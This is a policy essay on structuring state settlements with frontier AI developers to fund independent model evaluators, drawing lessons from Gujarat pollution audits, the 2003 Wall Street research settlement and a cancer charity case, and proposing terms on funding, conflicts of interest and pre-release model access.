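The best evidence comes from factories in India. When researchers stopped plants from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, the auditors became about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit. A 2003 settlement also separated Wall Street banks from the researchers they funded, but the money ended after five years and many investors never heard of the research. An AI settlement could copy the useful parts of both arrangements. It would also have to secure access to unreleased models, because a grant can't obtain that access if the developer refuses.

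### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly audits for heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and smoke, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

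*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed that the safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but testing a textile plant properly cost around 40,000 rupees ($800). At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The board thought the reports were too unreliable to use, and industry asked the court to abolish the audits because the board never followed up on them.

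For 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the board divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat at random into two groups. The old system continued at 240 plants. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) that covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
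- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, unannounced and usually within two weeks.
- In the second year, they tied the fee to accuracy, paying 35,000 rupees to the least accurate quarter of auditors and 52,500 to the most accurate half.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked plants that were still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

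The new arrangement removed most of these false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen or paid them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. But some cheating continued. At the plants with assigned auditors, 39 percent of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the colleges' readings.

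Plants also polluted less once their auditors reported more honestly. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall was 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. How the board enforced the limit probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was slightly over the limit.

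### Which of the changes mattered most?

The trial cannot show the effect of each change separately, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing them separately would have required many more plants. The changes also depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee but no re-checks could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would have plenty of customers even with re-checks.

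Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. Auditors working under the old system also reported more accurately after a recent re-check. These findings suggest that incentive pay and re-checks both helped, but the researchers did not vary either at random, so another cause is possible. A settlement that copied only the central pool would be relying on one part of a package that worked as a whole.

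Some parts of the Gujarat trial would be hard to copy for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but only a few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year when the work is complex, as in financial auditing.

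Re-checks would transfer better, since a second evaluator could repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. But linking the first evaluator's pay to the re-check results would be risky, because there is no agreed correct result to compare them with. An evaluator that found a rare and dangerous behaviour could lose money because the second evaluator had missed it.

The Gujarat reform was fairly cheap. The researchers estimated its gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at about $7,300, but warned that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

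### Banks buy research they did not choose

Large investment banks publish research advising customers which shares to buy. They also earn fees from the companies they write about by helping them raise money or merge. In the early 2000s, regulators accused the banks of letting their dealmakers push analysts to praise those companies.

In 2003, ten banks settled with authorities including New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A federal judge approved the deal that October, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*, and two more banks settled on similar terms in 2004. Time (2009) reported that the twelve banks agreed to spend a total of $432.5 million over five years to give their customers research from independent firms.

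The banks paid for the research but did not choose the researchers. Under the *Final Judgment as to Defendant J.P. Morgan Securities Inc* (2003), the bank provided $25 million for an independent consultant to spend on research. It also put $1.25 million in escrow, an account neither side controls, to cover the consultant's fees. J.P. Morgan could not recover any research money left after five years. That money would be split equally between the two industry bodies that policed stockbrokers, for their regulation and enforcement work. The bank therefore had nothing to gain from slow spending, although the two bodies did.

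The terms attached to an order by the Alabama Securities Commission (2003) required Citigroup to have contracts with at least three research firms at a time. Citigroup also had to print a notice on the first page of its own reports telling customers that they could get independent research for free where it was available.

By some estimates, 60 to 70 firms sold research under the settlement. It is less clear how many people read it. Time reported that the banks made little effort to advertise the research, but Michael Mayhew, whose company tracked the industry, said that brokers did read it and passed it on to clients. Investment Executive reported that 40 percent of investors in an April 2005 survey had never heard of the settlement. Standard & Poor's, which commissioned the survey, was one of the largest sellers of the research, so it had a reason to draw attention to this lack of awareness.

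Studies of quality looked mainly at the banks' own analysts. The federal Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the studies for Congress, and its *Securities Research* (2012) concluded that the settlement and related rules were associated with better stock recommendations. One study that Time described found that analysts no longer favoured their bank's clients when issuing "buy" ratings, but were still reluctant to tell investors to sell those clients' shares.

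These findings do not show that the purchased research was accurate, or even that it made the banks' analysts more honest. The settlement also separated the analysts from the dealmakers, for example by barring dealmakers from decisions about analysts' pay, and this separation may explain most of the improvement.

The obligation to buy research expired at the end of July 2009, according to *Unbiased stock info may get scarcer* (Scott, 2009). Some small firms had come to depend on the money. James Gellert, who ran a research firm, expected many of them to merge or "dry up and go away". Spending on independent research was on course to fall 24 percent from its 2008 level, according to Cooley's *Independent Analyst Research Fades*. The end of the settlement was not the only cause of the decline, because the financial crisis was also forcing customers to cut costs.

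### Cancer grants with fixed eligibility rules

A smaller case shows how attorneys general can give up the choice of recipients. In 2015, all fifty states, the District of Columbia and the Federal Trade Commission sued four sham cancer charities that had collected more than $187 million from donors. Only about 3 percent had gone to cancer patients in the United States, in the form of care packages. The settlements closed the charities, and a receiver sold their remaining assets.

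About $2.5 million was left to distribute in 2019. Refunding the donors would have returned little more than a penny for each dollar they gave. The governments instead hired Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages giving for others, as grant administrator to select and pay recipients. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office explained that only cancer centres designated by the National Cancer Institute could receive grants, and only for work on breast or childhood cancer. The administrator also had to monitor the grants and report on them in detail.

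The institute had designated the centres for their scientific record, not for this settlement, so an attorney general could not write the eligibility rules to suit a favourite hospital. The drawback was that a good clinic without the designation could not apply, and a designated centre could apply only if invited.

AI evaluation has no comparable list yet, and California's criteria for independent verification organisations may not exist until 2028. The sham charities in the cancer case had closed, so they could not offer a hospital future business. A frontier developer will still be hiring evaluators after it settles, so an administrator would also have to check evaluators for this conflict of interest.

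### A model term for a $5 million payment

Suppose California accuses a developer of concealing a serious model failure. The developer agrees to pay a civil penalty and to spend another $5 million on independent testing. Of that $5 million, the grant administrator could receive $250,000, the same 5 percent that J.P. Morgan added for its consultant, and a second evaluator could receive $500,000 to re-check the results. That would leave $4.25 million for the main evaluator, or about $1.4 million a year for three years. At $300,000 a year each, this would pay for four researchers and leave around $200,000 a year for computing.

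The table gives one version of the terms.

| Element | Proposed term | Conflict it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Published criteria, with a limit on recent income from the developer | The developer or attorney general favours a familiar firm | Rules out some experienced evaluators |
| Grant administrator | An outside body runs an open competition and picks the winner | Either side trades the grant for something else in the negotiations | $250,000 and several months |
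| Disclosure | Applicants publish their money, computing credits and job offers from any developer, and their ties to the attorney general | Hidden relationships | Paperwork, and less privacy for staff |
| Recusal | People with a financial tie take no part, and lead testers cannot join the developer for a year afterwards | Hope of a job or a rising share price | Harder recruitment |
| Publication rights | The evaluator publishes without the developer's or the state's approval | Pressure to soften or exaggerate findings | Some risk of revealing dangerous details |
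| Model access | The evaluator can test new models before release | Fear of losing access | Security work and possible delays for the developer |
| Payment | Fixed instalments over three years, whatever the findings | Rewards for lenient or harsh reports | The state cannot quickly drop a mediocre evaluator |
| Reporting | A yearly public report to the legislature | Spending that nobody elected to the legislature can see | Staff time, and some political attention |

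The limit on income from the developer should be a share of what the applicant spends on AI testing, to avoid the dispute over budgets that arose in the Google Buzz case. Under a 10 percent limit, a university laboratory that spent $2 million a year on testing could take up to $200,000 from the developer. Free computing credits should count toward the limit at the price other customers pay.

A 10 percent limit on income from developers would exclude evaluators that get most of their income from developers' fees, and those evaluators may know the most about testing unreleased models. The parties could exclude fewer of them by applying the limit only to income from the developer in the case. An evaluator paid by that developer's rivals could then apply, but it would have to disclose those contracts, because the rivals might welcome a harsh report.

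The developer and the attorney general would still need some say over the administrator, since both have to sign the settlement. They could choose the administrator together and then intervene only to object to an applicant for a stated reason. The term should also set a date for choosing the evaluator, so that the money does not sit unspent as Oklahoma's Purdue endowment did.

The waiting period before evaluators can work for a developer they tested is harder to set. The Wall Street settlement banned the monitor who checked each bank's compliance from working for that bank for three years afterwards. Three years is a long time in AI research, and a specialist who can earn more at a developer might turn the evaluation job down. A one-year ban that applied only to the people who lead the tests would protect independence less but deter fewer candidates. It would still be stricter than California's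 new law on AI auditors, which requires no wait after the audit.

Before publication, the developer could have 30 days to correct errors and point out details that might help an attacker. A security expert chosen by the administrator would settle any disagreement about a detail. The Wall Street monitors worked under weaker terms, which let a bank comment on a draft and ask for confidential treatment of its commercial information, and exempted the final report from public disclosure. A right to comment helps make a report accurate, but the public would learn nothing about the model from a secret report.

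The settlement should also leave out any ban on "personal attacks" like the one Lorillard used against the tobacco foundation. A published report can still go unread, as the banks' free research often did, so the settlement could require the developer to link to it from the model's documentation.

Fixed instalments would protect the evaluator from both sides of the settlement. The developer would pay the full $5 million into escrow at the start, so it could not hold back the third year's money after a bad second year. The administrator could stop payment for fraud or missing work, but not because of the evaluator's conclusions. Any unspent money would go to another evaluator, not to the developer or the attorney general's office.

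Three years of funding can still create the dependence that hurt the small research firms in 2009. One remedy is to cap the grant at a third of the evaluator's budget. An organisation spending $6 million a year could take the whole $1.4 million and survive losing it. The cap would exclude a new group with four employees, even one with better ideas, unless the administrator split the money among several recipients.

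The report to the legislature would list the payments, the tests, the faults found and whether the developer fixed them. Legislators could not cancel the grant, because the developer would have paid the administrator directly, but they could see whether the arrangement worked before an attorney general used it again. The drawback of reporting to legislators is that they could complain in public about an evaluator they disliked.

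### Why money without access buys little

With $1.4 million a year and no special access, an evaluator could test a model only after its release and with the developer's filters in place, which block some dangerous requests. If a request were refused, the evaluator could not tell whether the model lacked a dangerous ability or the filter had hidden it. Anyone who later stole the model or found a way around the filter could use a hidden ability.

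A grant gives the developer no reason to supply what is missing, but a settlement can make access a duty that a court will enforce. The duty would have to be specific. A promise of "reasonable access" could mean two days with a restricted version. The consent judgment could instead require that:

- the evaluator gets each new frontier model at least 30 days before release, and also gets models that the developer uses only internally
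- it can test the model both with and without the usual filters
- it receives the developer's own safety test results and enough free computing to run its tests
- the developer cannot end the access without permission from the attorney general or the court.

Parts of this have a precedent. Citigroup had to give its monitor any non-privileged documents the monitor reasonably requested and make its employees supply information, and it could not dismiss the monitor without written approval from the SEC's staff. The judgment against J.P. Morgan also bound any company that later took over its investment banking or research business, a term that would matter if a developer sold its models to another firm. But the monitors checked whether banks followed the settlement and did not test products before release. A developer could fairly argue that an unreleased model is more valuable to a thief than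 a bank's compliance records, and the evaluator would have to meet strict security rules.

Developers would probably object most to the timing. If the evaluator received a model late, a 30-day rule could delay the release while a competitor launched its own model. The developer can avoid most of the delay by sharing the model during internal testing. The developer will still want a limit, so the settlement could allow the release after 30 days even if the evaluator hasn't finished. The evaluator would be guaranteed a chance to warn people but couldn't stop the launch.

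An attorney general who has to choose between getting evaluators more money and getting them access to a developer's models should often choose access. Suppose the developer offers either $5 million without access or $3 million with it. Foundations already pay for some independent testing and could make up the missing $2 million, but they can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model. Access would also help an evaluator that refuses any money connected with AI companies.

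New York could ask for access even if its ban on earmarks blocked the grant, because access involves no payment.

Court-ordered access ends when the judgment does, and the evaluator would then depend on the developer's goodwill again. Setting the access at five years and the grant at three would delay that dependence and give the evaluator time to find other income while it still had access to new models.

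### Would a public agency be more accountable?

A critic could accept all of these terms and still object that testing dangerous technology is a public job, which a public agency could do with money from the budget or from a levy on developers. Legislators would set the agency's powers, question its director and answer to voters for its failures, while grant administrators are not elected.

A levy would also raise money more reliably. If five developers each paid $1 million a year, the agency would receive $5 million every year, the amount the model settlement provides once. A statute could require every developer to provide access, whereas a settlement binds only the company that signed it.

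The Wall Street settlement had this last problem. Its banks had to follow terms that did not apply to competitors offering the same services, and GAO warned that investors might not get the same protection from every firm. GAO recommended that the SEC formally assess whether the remaining terms should become general rules. Laroia and Slaiman favour using settlement money for research on AI harms and call state legislation "the most durable vehicle" for such a fund.

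But public funding does not guarantee good testing. Gujarat's High Court introduced private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing. An AI agency would have to compete with developers for staff while paying state salaries, and a governor who wanted an AI company to build in the state might prefer that the agency publish nothing alarming. Legislators could cut the agency's appropriation in a bad budget year. A levy is safer, but legislators could divert that money too, as California did with its mortgage settlement money.

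The Gujarat trial is better evidence for giving a public body power over the companies being tested than for having that body run the tests. Private auditors took the measurements, but they reported to a public board that could make plants accept an assigned auditor and could shut down the worst polluters. A grant administrator has neither power. In the nearest equivalent for AI, a levy would fund a central pool, an agency would assign evaluators and re-check their work, and private or university teams would run the tests.

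Even that design had only a two-year trial, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the colleges doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. The researchers also raised the money for the pool themselves, so the plants never had to pay a levy that they might have lobbied to cut.

The objection is therefore a strong argument for legislation but a weaker reason to refuse a settlement in the meantime. No state yet has an agency that tests frontier models in this way, and an attorney general with a case against a developer could obtain access to its next model within months. A settlement can also let a later law replace its terms. Citigroup's settlement allowed new SEC rules to replace most of its requirements, and in 2010 a court removed many of the requirements that industry rules had since covered. An AI settlement could likewise end its access terms once a statute required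 the same access from every developer.
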